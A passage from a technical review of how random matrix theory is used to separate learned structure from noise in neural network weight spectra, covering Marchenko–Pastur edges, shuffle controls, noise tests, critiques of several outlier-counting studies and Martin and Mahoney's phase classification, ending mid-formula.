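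The Marchenko–Pastur edge is too high for a square orthogonal matrix, and an analyst who uses it will miss learned structure. Adding an unrelated learned direction of strength θ raises the matrix's largest singular value from 1 to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2, so a direction of any positive strength stands out. But that value passes the Marchenko–Pastur edge at 2 only if θ is above 1.5. In a matrix of independent noise with the same variance, the threshold would be 1.

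Training spreads out the spike at 1, so the spectrum of a partly trained orthogonal layer can look like a narrow bulk. The sign to look for is a bulk much narrower than the band predicted from the variance of the entries.

### Noise that changes during training

Weight decay shrinks the initial noise during training, while the random batches add new noise. If α is now the learning rate and each batch has B examples, a step of stochastic gradient descent adds a random error to each weight with variance α²v/B, where v is the variance of that weight's gradient between examples. With a weight-decay coefficient ω, the two effects balance when the noise variance reaches

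σ² ≈ αv/(2ωB).

With the learning rate and decay of the earlier example (0.01 and 0.0001), the variance of the initial noise halves about every 350,000 steps. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) derives a steady state that depends on α/ω in the same way, but for the noise in recent parameter updates instead of the weights.

If those errors were independent and of equal variance, the trained noise would still obey the Marchenko–Pastur law with a new σ, and re-estimating σ would be enough. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, start from this assumption and derive how each singular value moves. In their equation three things act on it: the gradient along its own pair of directions, a random kick, and a repulsion from the other singular values that grows as they approach. With m ≤ n and D for the strength of the noise, the terms due to noise alone are

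αD · [(n − m + 1)/(2sₖ) + Σ sₖ/(sₖ² − sⱼ²)],

plus the random kick, where the sum runs over the other singular values.

The printed coefficients in Olsen and colleagues' equations are too small. Independent noise with variance 2αD on each of mn entries raises the sum of squared singular values at a rate of 2αD·mn, but the printed equations give αD·m(n + 2), about half that. The bracket should be (n − m)/sₖ + Σ 2sₖ/(sₖ² − sⱼ²). Forecasts that use the printed version will underestimate how fast the bulk spreads for a given D.

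They also derive a gamma-type density for the end of training, proportional to s^((n−m+1)/2) · e^(−bs²), and present it as an explanation for the tails of trained spectra. But this density has no power-law tail, because its factor e^(−bs²) falls faster than any power of s. The derivation also drops the repulsion and replaces the gradient with a steady pull towards smaller values. Under such a pull and equal noise, every weight settles into an independent Gaussian and the exact spectrum is again Marchenko–Pastur, so a tail has to come from learned structure or unequal noise.

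Olsen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on Shakespeare and two image classifiers on standard datasets. Before training, the histogram matched the Marchenko–Pastur curve and had no outliers. After 200 batches, there were more values near the edge than the curve predicted. After 400, the bulk had moved to the right and a shoulder of large values lay outside it. They call equal noise in all directions an idealisation and suspect that unequal noise causes much of the mismatch.

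We can expect unequal noise because each update is an error signal times an activation. Weights attached to strongly active inputs receive larger random errors, and so do weights into neurons with large error signals. The noise variance then differs across rows and columns, and the plain edge is too low. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives a small example in which the noise alone shapes the spectrum. Its theory predicts that each singular value equals the fourth root of the noise variance along its direction, so a direction with 16 times the variance has a singular value twice as large. Averages over five training runs closely matched this prediction. Weight decay pulled the singular values towards 1, their value in that set-up when all the weights are zero.

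Training settings also affect the bulk. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, showed that the final distribution of squared singular values depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio α/B. They tested this by training 7,500 copies of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer generative model, with 10 × 10 weights for each setting. The spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues grew as √(α/B), as predicted.

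In a companion study, *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, for which no exact theory is available. The model was a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer. They fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve to its 64 × 16 key matrices, with σ² and the area under the curve as free parameters. During training, the fitted σ² rose from 1/3 to closer to 1, depending on the layer, and 15–25% of the spectral weight moved into a tail outside the curve.

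At σ² = 1, the median of the bulk lies above the edge that the initial σ² implies, so an analyst who kept the initial value would classify more than half of the bulk as outliers. The study suggests further randomisation as a possible cause of the increase in σ², but each matrix has only 16 singular values, so even when these are pooled over at least 50 training runs, some of the increase could be learned structure that the fit absorbed.

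In the same model, the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues followed the random-matrix prediction throughout training, even after the eigenvalue histogram stopped fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law. Agreement in the spacings is therefore not evidence that the Marchenko–Pastur edge is in the right place.

### What a shuffle can separate

A shuffled matrix has the same mean, variance and extreme entries as the original, so an outlier that disappears after the shuffle depended on how the weights were arranged. An outlier that remains comes from the values alone. For example, one entry of 2.0 in the 1024 × 4096 matrix produces a singular value near 2.49 wherever it sits, so the outlier remains after a shuffle. Four entries of 0.7 in one row have a combined strength of 1.4 and produce an outlier near 2.09. A shuffle almost certainly moves them to different rows and columns, where each one alone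 is below the 0.9 needed to produce an outlier.

| Cause | Original matrix | Shuffled copy | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction spread over many weights | Outlier | No outlier | None from the entries alone |
| Unequal row or column variances | Values above the plain edge | No outlier | Mean square of each row and column |
| Single very large entries | Outliers | Outliers remain | Largest entries against σ(mn)^(1/4) |
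| Non-zero mean | One outlier | Outlier remains | Mean against σ/(mn)^(1/4) |
| Orthogonal initialisation | Bulk too narrow | Ordinary band | Width of the histogram |

Unequal variances can produce an outlier that disappears when all the entries are permuted, as the table shows, although such a disappearance is often taken as a sign of learning. To rule out unequal row variances, the analyst can permute the entries only within each row, which preserves each row's variance. In the example with two kinds of row, a copy permuted this way would still reach about 2.15, like the original. Permuting within columns controls for unequal column variances.

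### Outliers that survive the shuffle

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, depart from the usual use of the shuffle by looking for outliers in the shuffled matrix itself. They call these outliers correlation traps and propose them as a warning of overfitting that can be computed from the weights alone. For each layer, they fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the spectrum of the shuffled weights and count the eigenvalues above the fitted edge plus a Tracy–Widom margin. Martin's WeightWatcher tool automates the procedure.

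Prakash and Martin needed networks known to overfit late in training, so they used grokking, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly while still doing badly on test data, and only much later begins to generalise. They kept training far beyond that point, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They call this third phase anti-grokking. On accuracy alone it resembles the period before grokking, when training accuracy is also high and test accuracy poor.

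They used three tasks:

- **Handwritten digits.** A network with two hidden layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 images from the MNIST dataset for ten million steps. The main runs had no weight decay, and the initial weights were eight times their usual size.
- **Modular addition.** A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number.
- **Two-step facts.** An eight-layer GPT-2-style model learned an artificial set of facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of them into new facts.

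The trap counts separated the phases cleanly. The table gives the average number per layer, with standard deviations where Prakash and Martin report them.

| Layers | Before grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Digits, first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 ± 0 |
| Digits, second layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
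| Modular addition, mean of eight layers | 0 | 0 | 4.9 ± 1.6 |

In modular addition, each of the eight layers went from no traps to between three and seven. Average test accuracy in the three phases was 40%, 97% and 68%. The GPT-2-style model followed the same pattern, with traps appearing near the point of lowest test loss. With weight decay, the digit network had fewer traps and lost less test accuracy.

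Prakash and Martin also checked whether the number of traps depended only on the size of the weights. They perturbed the digit network to change its overall scale, and traps again appeared only in the last phase, with counts of 7.0, 1.2 and 5.5 in the three layers. The third count is doubtful because the last layer has only ten singular values, so over half of them would be outliers. Repeating the shuffle changed the counts slightly but kept the phases distinct, and other random seeds gave the same order of events, though the study describes both checks only in words.

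The evidence suggests that large weights cause the traps. The weight distributions of all three layers of the digit network developed extreme values during anti-grokking. Prakash and Martin usually found several large or moderately large entries behind a trap rather than a single giant one. This agrees with the criterion for large entries, which requires a lone weight in the 784 × 200 first layer to exceed about 20σ to produce a trap. Large weights would also plausibly explain the effect of weight decay, which limits how far any weight can grow. However, a non-zero mean would also survive the shuffle, and the method does not distinguish it from large weights.

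#### Sorting the traps

A trap may not affect what the network does. To test whether it does, Prakash and Martin replaced one trap at a time with a suitable random vector and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, between the network's outputs before and after. The inputs were random tokens for the two transformers and Gaussian noise for the digit network, so the test needs no real data.

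To test whether the score was meaningful, they compared it with the change in test accuracy after the same replacement. They used the first, middle and last checkpoints from anti-grokking for the digit and addition networks, and one layer from one checkpoint for the GPT-2-style model. Within a model, a higher score went with a larger change in accuracy. The scale differs between models, so scores cannot be compared across them.

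They call a trap benign if replacing it hardly changes test accuracy, and harmful if replacing it changes accuracy in either direction. Replacing many of the traps lowered test accuracy, so the network was relying on them. "Influential" would be a better label for this group than "harmful". Without test data, the score indicates how much a trap matters but not whether replacing it would help the network.

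One trap in the digit network does seem to harm its predictions. During anti-grokking, the network assigned almost any Gaussian noise image to the digit 5, and most images with scrambled pixels to a few classes, mainly 5. Replacing a first-layer trap direction with random numbers substantially reduced this bias on real test images. When Prakash and Martin removed a concentrated trap and continued training, it usually came back.

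#### Screening gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin then counted traps in two open-weight OpenAI reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found large numbers in both. They suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data in potentially harmful ways.

That goes beyond the evidence. In the three small tasks, Prakash and Martin linked traps to overfitting by following a network through training and watching its test accuracy fall. For gpt-oss, they had no earlier copies of the model or test results to compare with, and they did not report replacing any of the traps. Large individual weights could have arisen there for other reasons. In their limitations section, they more cautiously call the gpt-oss results screening evidence that does not establish harmful behaviour, and they warn against using trap counts as general scores of quality or safety.

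## Testing whether the outlier count is right

An outlier count depends on the shape convention, the estimate of σ, the finite-size margin and the null model. A mistake in any of these can still produce a plausible number, and nobody knows the true count for a trained matrix. But an analyst can test the same code on matrices built to have a known count.

### Pure noise and planted signals

The first test runs the whole procedure on a Gaussian noise matrix with the same m and n as the trained one and a similar σ. The procedure should still estimate σ, because that step is the most likely to go wrong. Serious mistakes show up in the first noise matrix, but checking the threshold takes many more. With a 95% threshold, about one noise matrix in twenty should have an outlier, and very few should have more than one. Among 200 noise matrices, anything from 4 to 16 with an outlier is consistent with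 a correct threshold.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) includes a visual version of this test. The spectrum of an untrained 768 × 768 matrix matches the predicted curve, while a key matrix of the same width from the fifth block of a trained Pythia language model has outliers beyond it.

The second test adds signals of known strength to the noise. Each signal is a matrix θuvᵀ, where θ is its strength and u and v are random unit vectors with m and n entries. The formula for s² in the section on noise variance predicts where the outlier should appear. In a 1024 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02, signals of strength 1.1, 1.5 and 4 should produce singular values near 1.95, 2.14 and 4.25. Some of the signals should be only a little stronger than the weakest one the method could detect, because a test with only strong signals can't reveal misses near the edge. Adding ten or more signals at once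 also helps, since the bias in most estimates of σ grows with the number of signals.

Both tests are needed because a threshold inside the bulk finds every planted signal and fails only the noise test, while a threshold far above the bulk passes the noise test but can miss planted signals. For example, code that confuses Q with β doubles the threshold for this matrix. It correctly reports no outliers in noise, but it misses every planted signal weaker than about 3.6.

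### The noise test applied to eleven transformers

Dewage and colleagues studied attention in models from BERT to LLaMA-3. In LLaMA-1-7B, the average query matrix had 1,509 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and these outliers held 89% of the squared norm. That is a very large number for a method meant to find a few directions that stand out from noise, and the study left shuffled and randomly initialised controls to future work.

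One estimate of the noise variance is median(s²)/(1 + γ), where γ = n/m is the longer side over the shorter. It assumes that the median is the midpoint of the band, σ²(m + n), but most of the density's mass is near the lower end. For a square matrix, the median is 0.653nσ², while the midpoint is 2nσ². The correct divisor comes from the median of the Marchenko–Pastur law, as in Gavish and Donoho's method.

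The edge for this estimate is σ̂²(1 + √γ)². If the study used it, then for pure noise the threshold on s² is μ_β/(1 + β) times the true edge, where μ_β is the Marchenko–Pastur median. This factor is 0.33 for a square matrix and 0.73 for a 1024 × 4096 one. The table compares what pure noise would give under this formula with the published averages per layer.

| Matrix | Shape | Outliers in noise | Outliers reported | Squared norm above the cut, noise | Squared norm above the cut, reported |
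|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B, query | 4096 × 4096 | 1,290 | 1,509 | 72% | 89% |
| LLaMA-1-7B, value | 4096 × 4096 | 1,290 | 1,391 | 72% | 80% |
| BERT-base, query | 768 × 768 | 241 | 275 | 72% | 87% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1024 × 4096 | 137 | 341 | 25% | 75% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1024 × 4096 | 137 | 219 | 25% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, value | 512 × 3584 | 46 | 73 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 256 × 1536 | 26 | 27 | 18% | 18% |
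| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 × 896 | 11 | 13 | 15% | 16% |

The last two rows are good evidence for this reading of the formula, because both the counts and the shares of squared norm almost match pure noise. The published numbers alone also show that the cut lies inside the bulk. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the 13 of 128 values counted as outliers hold 15.6% of the squared norm, so their average squared value is 1.54 times the overall average. The true edge for this shape is between 1.8 and 1.9 times the overall average, so at least some of the 13 must lie below it.

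The missing finite-size margin matters little compared with the misplaced median, which adds more than a thousand outliers in a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Dewage and colleagues mention that their estimator is approximate, but they say it differs "slightly" from the exact median and expect trouble at unusual aspect ratios. The error is in fact largest for square matrices, the most common shape in their sample, and shrinks as the matrix becomes more elongated.

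#### Which findings survive

One of the study's main findings concerns grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices have fewer rows. In LLaMA-3-8B, query matrices averaged 1,535 outliers and value matrices averaged 219, a sevenfold gap. Dewage and colleagues interpret this as a sign that value matrices spread their learned structure thinly over many directions. Pure noise matrices of the same two shapes would give a ninefold gap, so the observed gap is not evidence about what the matrices learned.

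Comparisons between matrices of the same shape hold up better, because the noise level is the same for both. Key and value matrices in LLaMA-3-8B are both 1024 × 4096, and the key matrices have more outliers (341 against 219) and a much larger share of their squared norm above the cut. So the value matrices look closer to noise than the key matrices. The decline in this share from early to late layers also comes from comparing matrices of the same shape. Even in these comparisons, the excess over noise does not equal the number of learned directions, because the cut is somewhere inside the bulk.

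The study also flags single entries more than four standard deviations from zero. Its table of flagged entries appears to contain the singular-value counts by mistake. For LLaMA-3-8B it lists 49,133 for the query matrices, 10,921 for the key matrices and 7,012 for the value matrices, which are the average outlier counts per layer times 32 layers. Dewage and colleagues later set the flagged entries to zero, and these numbered 883,337, 234,239 and 98,866 respectively. Their statement that query and output matrices hold roughly 85–93% of flagged entries under grouped-query attention is therefore based on the singular-value counts. For the shapes in LLaMA-3-8B, pure noise would give those two matrices 90%.

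Gaussian noise would have about 34,000 flagged entries in the query matrices and 8,500 in each of the other two. The trained matrices have between 12 and 28 times as many. Noise also doesn't explain what the study calls persistent dimensions, which are rows or columns with a norm more than four standard deviations above the average in at least three layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, dimension 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and dimension 2533 in the query matrices of all 32. In equal-variance noise, the chance of even one dimension recurring in three layers is below one in a million. The null model assumes a common variance, which these rows and columns violate, so some genuine outliers in these matrices may come from a few unusually large rows or columns.

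#### What the ablations still show

Dewage and colleagues also tested the split by ablation. They set groups of singular values to zero and measured the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. These were HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text; guessing scores 25%), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects; 25%) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning; 50%). The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after ablation.

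| Model and matrices | Singular values set to zero | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all four | 112,458, every value above the cut | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, all four | 139,423 random values below it | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | 139,754 random values below it | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
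| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | 186,273 random values below it | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output | 47,676 random values below it | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 7,013 random values below it | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

The Mistral result shows that the largest singular values are essential to the network, but not that the cut separates signal from noise. The values above the cut hold between 44% and 88% of the squared norm, depending on the matrix, and losing that much would probably wreck the model even if the cut were in the wrong place. The control removes as many values as there are outliers, or three-quarters as many, but these hold much less of the squared norm. In LLaMA-2-7B, the 186,273 random values held roughly 7–11% of each matrix's squared norm. Also, no single model went through both kinds of removal, so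 the comparison is between Mistral and LLaMA.

The experiments that removed values below the cut are more informative, and the threshold error strengthens their evidence. The study's cut was lower than the edge that a correct median estimate would give, so the removed values were well inside the bulk, and accuracy still fell. On MMLU, LLaMA-1-7B lost 6.0 of the 10.2 points it had above chance, and LLaMA-2-7B lost 12.9 of 20.8.

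The effect was most extreme in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where removing about a quarter of the singular values below the cut reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Size may partly explain this, since the removed values held about 15% of the squared norm, twice the share removed from the output matrices. Either way, the bulk of these matrices matters a great deal to the model. Each removal used a single random selection, and Dewage and colleagues note that a fuller study would average over several.

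In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting the 234,239 flagged entries from the key matrices (0.17% of the total) lowered MMLU by 21.8 points. Deleting the 883,337 flagged entries from the query matrices lowered it by 17.2, and deleting the 98,866 from the value matrices lowered it by 4.8. These results don't depend on the spectral threshold, but they lack a control in which the same number of unflagged entries is deleted.

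### Comparing two estimators by their singular vectors

Two reasonable methods can give different outlier counts for the same real matrix, and tests on simulated noise can't show which count is right for that matrix. Nishikawa and colleagues proposed a score for choosing between thresholds, based on how well the singular vectors of the trained matrix match those of the hidden signal.

Noise tilts singular vectors as well as shifting singular values. Divide the noise by σ√n, so that its entries have variance 1/n, and let θ be the signal's strength on the same scale. For a large matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between the observed singular vector and the true one then approaches

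φ = 1 − β(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + β)).

A value of 1 means the vectors coincide. Nishikawa and colleagues say that no closed form is known for general σ and compute φ numerically. The formula above also works for general σ, because dividing a matrix by σ doesn't change its singular vectors.

They checked the formula for the limiting similarities by adding a matrix with two planted signals, of strengths 3 and 2, to 100 noise matrices at each of three sizes from 100 × 200 to 500 × 1000. The measured similarities were 0.940–0.941 and 0.859–0.861, within 0.001 of the theoretical values. This confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that the outlier counts are right, because both signals were far stronger than the detection limit (0.84 on the same scale) and the test used the true σ.

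The signal in a trained matrix is unknown, so they estimated each θ from the observed singular value and σ̂, converted it to φ, and averaged φ over all the outliers, giving more weight to values further above the threshold. They used this average to compare BEMA with Gaussian broadening, a fit to the smoothed histogram. The networks were a fully connected classifier and modified versions of LeNet and AlexNet, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. They chose these networks because an earlier test had rejected heavy-tailed spectra for them.

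| Layer (shorter side) | Data | Outliers, BEMA | Outliers, broadening | Score, BEMA | Score, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1 (1,024) | MNIST | 51 | 47 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Fully connected network, layer 1 (1,024) | CIFAR-10 | 226 | 260 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| LeNet, convolution 2 (250) | MNIST | 28 | 28 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| LeNet, fully connected 1 (500) | CIFAR-10 | 138 | 117 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
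| AlexNet, fully connected 2 (4,096) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 0.942 | 0.941 |

On MNIST the two methods never differed by more than four outliers. On CIFAR-10, where the Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted less well, they differed by up to 34, and neither method was consistently higher. Both methods scored nearly the same, and accuracy didn't separate them either. When Nishikawa and colleagues discarded everything below the threshold in every layer of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.3% with both methods, and choosing the higher-scoring method for each layer gave 76.4%. Where the counts differ, at least one must be wrong, but these accuracies don't show which.

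To support the score, they varied the number of singular values kept in one layer of each network and compared the score with test accuracy. The correlations, averaged over ten training runs, were between 0.85 and 0.93. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because accuracy tends to rise and then level off as a layer keeps more singular values, and any other quantity that follows a similar curve would correlate with it.

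A bigger weakness of the score is that it relies on the same σ̂ as the threshold. If an analyst underestimates σ by 10% in a 1024 × 4096 matrix of pure noise, the largest singular value lies well above the edge calculated from σ̂, and the formula gives it a similarity of about 0.73 to a signal that doesn't exist. A low σ̂ increases both the number of apparent outliers and their estimated alignment, so the score can favour the worse estimate of σ. The score is useful for judging how far to trust an outlier's direction once σ is known, but the noise test has to come first.

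### A bootstrap threshold

Both methods above assume that the noise has a common variance. The usual statistical tool for avoiding an estimate of σ is the bootstrap, which imitates sampling variation by resampling or reweighting the data. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, found that it is not generally reliable for eigenvalues when the data matrix has comparable numbers of rows and columns, though it does work when a few large directions dominate.

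Ding, Hu and Xie (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices*, proposed a modified version that produces a confidence interval for the edge and counts the eigenvalues above its upper end. A related study, *Multiplier Bootstrap and Edge Phase Transitions of High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2026), constructs bootstrap intervals for the edge and for the strengths of the signals. Ding and colleagues designed their method for data with n samples of p variables. In a weight matrix, the columns would play the part of samples, which allows the rows to have different variances. The steps are:

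1. Subtract each row's average, compute the eigenvalues s²/n, and choose a rank r₀ that should be larger than the number of signals.
2. Multiply each column's contribution to WWᵀ by a random factor with mean 1. The factor is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. Record the r₀-th largest eigenvalue of the result.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and compute the mean and standard deviation of the recorded values. Reweighting moves the edge, so the difference between the actual r₀-th eigenvalue and the mean serves as a correction.
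4. Reweight once more, add the correction to the new r₀-th eigenvalue, and put an interval around it of 1.96 standard deviations each way (for 95%).
5. Count the original eigenvalues above the upper end of the interval.

By design, the random factors add more variation than the Tracy–Widom fluctuation. This extra variation is approximately Gaussian, so ordinary Gaussian percentiles work in step 4. It also makes the test less sensitive, because a signal must exceed the detection limit by a margin that shrinks as n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/3) for methods that use the Tracy–Widom scale. For n = 4096, these powers are 0.25 and 0.06.

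Ding and colleagues use the noise test to choose N for each matrix shape. They generate Gaussian noise, for which they know the edge exactly, and pick the N whose intervals miss that edge at rates closest to 1%, 5% and 10%. This gave N = 4 for 200 × 500 matrices, 9 for 500 × 750 and 15 for 750 × 500.

They then tested the intervals on simulated data with zero, one or two planted signals and three noise models, two of which had unequal variances. With 1,000 runs per setting, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true edge in 93.3% to 96.0% of runs. When the noise had somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, coverage was 93.7% to 95.8%.

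In a harder test, they planted five equally strong signals in 200 × 500 data with unequal noise variances and compared nine counting methods. Their method found the correct count at lower signal strengths than most of the others. BEMA also did well but needed stronger signals. With very strong signals it was nearly always right, while the bootstrap method's accuracy levelled off near 99.5% because the 99% interval used in this test allows a false outlier half a per cent of the time.

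They also ran the nine methods on two real datasets, each with people from five populations. They expected four signals because five groups differ along four directions.

| Method | Gene expression (200 × 400) | Genotypes (1500 × 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of Ding, Hu and Xie | 4 | 4 |
| BEMA | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest of the nine | 0 | 0 |
| Highest of the nine | 31 | 288 |

The bootstrap method was the only one to find four signals in both matrices. But the population labels don't guarantee exactly four signals, since closely related populations may be hard to separate and gene expression also varies for reasons other than population. The more useful result is how widely the methods disagreed, with published methods finding anywhere from 0 to 288 signals in one matrix of genotypes.

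Before using this method on weights, an analyst should run the noise test on it, especially to check the choice of r₀. In the coverage tests, r₀ was one more than the true number of signals, which a user wouldn't know. In practice, Ding and colleagues suggest about 3 ln n, or 18 for their 200 × 500 matrices. But the 18th-largest value of pure noise at that size lies about 18 Tracy–Widom units below the edge, and the upper end of a 99% interval is only about 4 or 5 units above its centre. With r₀ = 18, the method would therefore report around ten outliers in pure noise, so the good counts in the five-signal test probably come from a smaller r₀. The problem shrinks only slowly as matrices get larger, because r₀ grows with n.

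The centre of the interval is also random, because step 4 uses a single extra reweighting. Two runs on the same matrix can give different thresholds and, if some values are close to the edge, different counts. Repeating the procedure a few dozen times would show how much the count varies.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The noise in the test has to match the object being tested. Attention scores, for instance, depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so an analyst may want to examine that product. Hayase, Collins and Karakida point out in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that a product of two independent random matrices does not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, even though each factor does. If both matrices are square, the squared singular values of the product reach 6.75 times their average, compared with 4 times for a single square matrix. The right control for such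 a product is therefore a product of two noise matrices.

The table lists symptoms that the tests can produce and where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of every size has the same large share of outliers | Wrong constant in the estimate of σ | Compare σ̂ with the σ used to generate the noise |
| Non-square noise fails but square noise passes | Division by the wrong side, or β and Q swapped | Check that the largest noise value is near σ(√n + √m) |
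| About one noise matrix in six has an outlier | No finite-size margin | Add the Tracy–Widom margin |
| The count changes when every weight is multiplied by ten | Wrong power of σ in the margin | Use Johnstone's scale |
| Noise has no outliers, but neither do matrices with clear planted signals | Edge too high | Re-estimate σ and check the units (s, s² or s²/n) |
| Weak planted signals disappear when a strong one is added | σ̂ includes the signal | Estimate σ from the middle of the spectrum |
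| Both tests pass, but the trained matrix has hundreds of outliers | The noise-plus-few-signals model doesn't fit | Plot the fitted curve over the bulk |
| Outliers remain after a full shuffle | Very large entries or a non-zero mean | Inspect the largest entries and the mean |
| Outliers remain after a shuffle within rows, but not after a full shuffle | Unequal row variances | Use El Karoui's edge for unequal variances |
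| Two runs on the same matrix give different counts | Random threshold, with values close to it | Repeat the run and report the range |
| Outliers appear in a product of two noise matrices | The Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't apply to products | Simulate the product and take the threshold from it |

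## What has been measured in trained networks

The weight matrices of small image classifiers usually have a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with a few outliers above it. Large networks are less consistent. Within a single transformer, one matrix can follow the law almost perfectly while another departs from it completely. Martin and Mahoney argue that large, well-trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra with no edge between signal and noise. Thamm and colleagues, who studied some of the same networks, argue instead that most singular values stay random after training and that only the largest carry what the network learned.

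### The 2018 survey

Martin and Mahoney fitted the Marchenko–Pastur curve to each layer separately, fixing the aspect ratio at its true value and choosing the σ that gave the best fit by eye. The table gives their results for six layers of three image classifiers. They also fitted a power law, with density proportional to x^(−α), to the large squared singular values x. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

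| Layer | Shape | Marchenko–Pastur fit | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, first fully connected | 2450 × 500 | Good, with outliers | not given |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 9216 × 4096 | Covers much of the bulk, no visible edge | 2.29 |
| AlexNet, second | 4096 × 4096 | No good fit | 2.25 |
| AlexNet, third | 4096 × 1000 | Poor in the bulk and at the edge | 3.02 |
| InceptionV3, auxiliary layer | 768 × 1000 | No good fit, two peaks | 5.26 |
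| InceptionV3, final layer | 1000 × 2048 | Barely fits | 4.48 |

LeNet5 separates cleanly into a bulk of squared singular values ending near 3.5, a thin group between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reaching almost 25. The nominal Glorot variance, 2/(m + n), predicts the bulk edge without any fitting. For a 2450 × 500 matrix, it puts the edge at (2/2950)(√2450 + √500)², which is 3.50. If the network started from that scheme, its noise kept the initial variance throughout training.

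AlexNet has no such reference point. In its first fully connected layer, the density falls off gradually from the bulk into a tail that reaches about 30, so the position of the edge depends on the σ the analyst picks. In the second layer, adjusting both σ and Q did not produce a good fit. In InceptionV3, a later classifier built from many small filters, the layer whose density has two peaks was harder still to fit. An edge at 5 looked plausible but gave a very poor fit, and an edge at 10 greatly overstated the variance of the bulk.

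Martin and Mahoney then fitted power laws to 24 layers from pretrained image classifiers and 82 from language-processing models of the time. More than 80% had an α between 2 and 4. They compared the power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law (a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off). Either the plain or the truncated power law always fitted best. These fits don't involve σ, so they can't show where an edge would lie or whether there is one.

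### Five phases and the batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney used the survey to classify trained layers into five phases, plus a sixth for layers that training has damaged. To show that one layer could pass through all five, they trained MiniAlexNet on CIFAR-10 with nine batch sizes from 500 down to 2 and pooled the spectra from ten runs at each size. The table describes the first fully connected layer, which is 4096 × 384.

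| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur band alone | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A shelf of values just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk plus spikes | Outliers well separated from the band | 32 |
| Bulk decay | Larger, more spread-out outliers and a deteriorating edge | Below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge | 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many singular values at zero | Only with extreme weight regularisation |

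The boundaries are loose. The layer with either 9 or 18 outliers, discussed under noise variance, is this same layer at batch size 16.

Test accuracy was best at small batch sizes. Martin and Mahoney concluded that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data, which makes the spectrum heavier-tailed and the network better at generalising. Their experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism. Because they kept the learning rate at 0.01, going from batch size 250 to 2 raised the ratio of learning rate to batch size 125-fold, and Aarts and colleagues later showed that this ratio governs the noise in the weights. The smaller batch size also raised the number of updates per pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from 200 to 25,000. Training accuracy began to drop above a batch size of about 100, so the networks with a pure random band had not fully learned their training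 data. Too little training is a simpler explanation for that band.

A fairer comparison would match the number of updates and scale the learning rate with the batch size. The experiment still shows that the same architecture can produce a clean band or a spectrum without an edge, depending on how it is trained, so an analyst can't choose between the two descriptions from the architecture alone.

### The case that most weights stay random

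Thamm and colleagues relied mainly on tests that don't require σ, which examine the gaps between singular values and the entries of the singular vectors. They did estimate σ² and the upper end of the bulk for individual spectra when they drew Marchenko–Pastur curves.

Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. If the analyst rescales the spectrum so that the average gap is 1, the gaps g closely follow the density

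(πg/2) · exp(−πg²/4),

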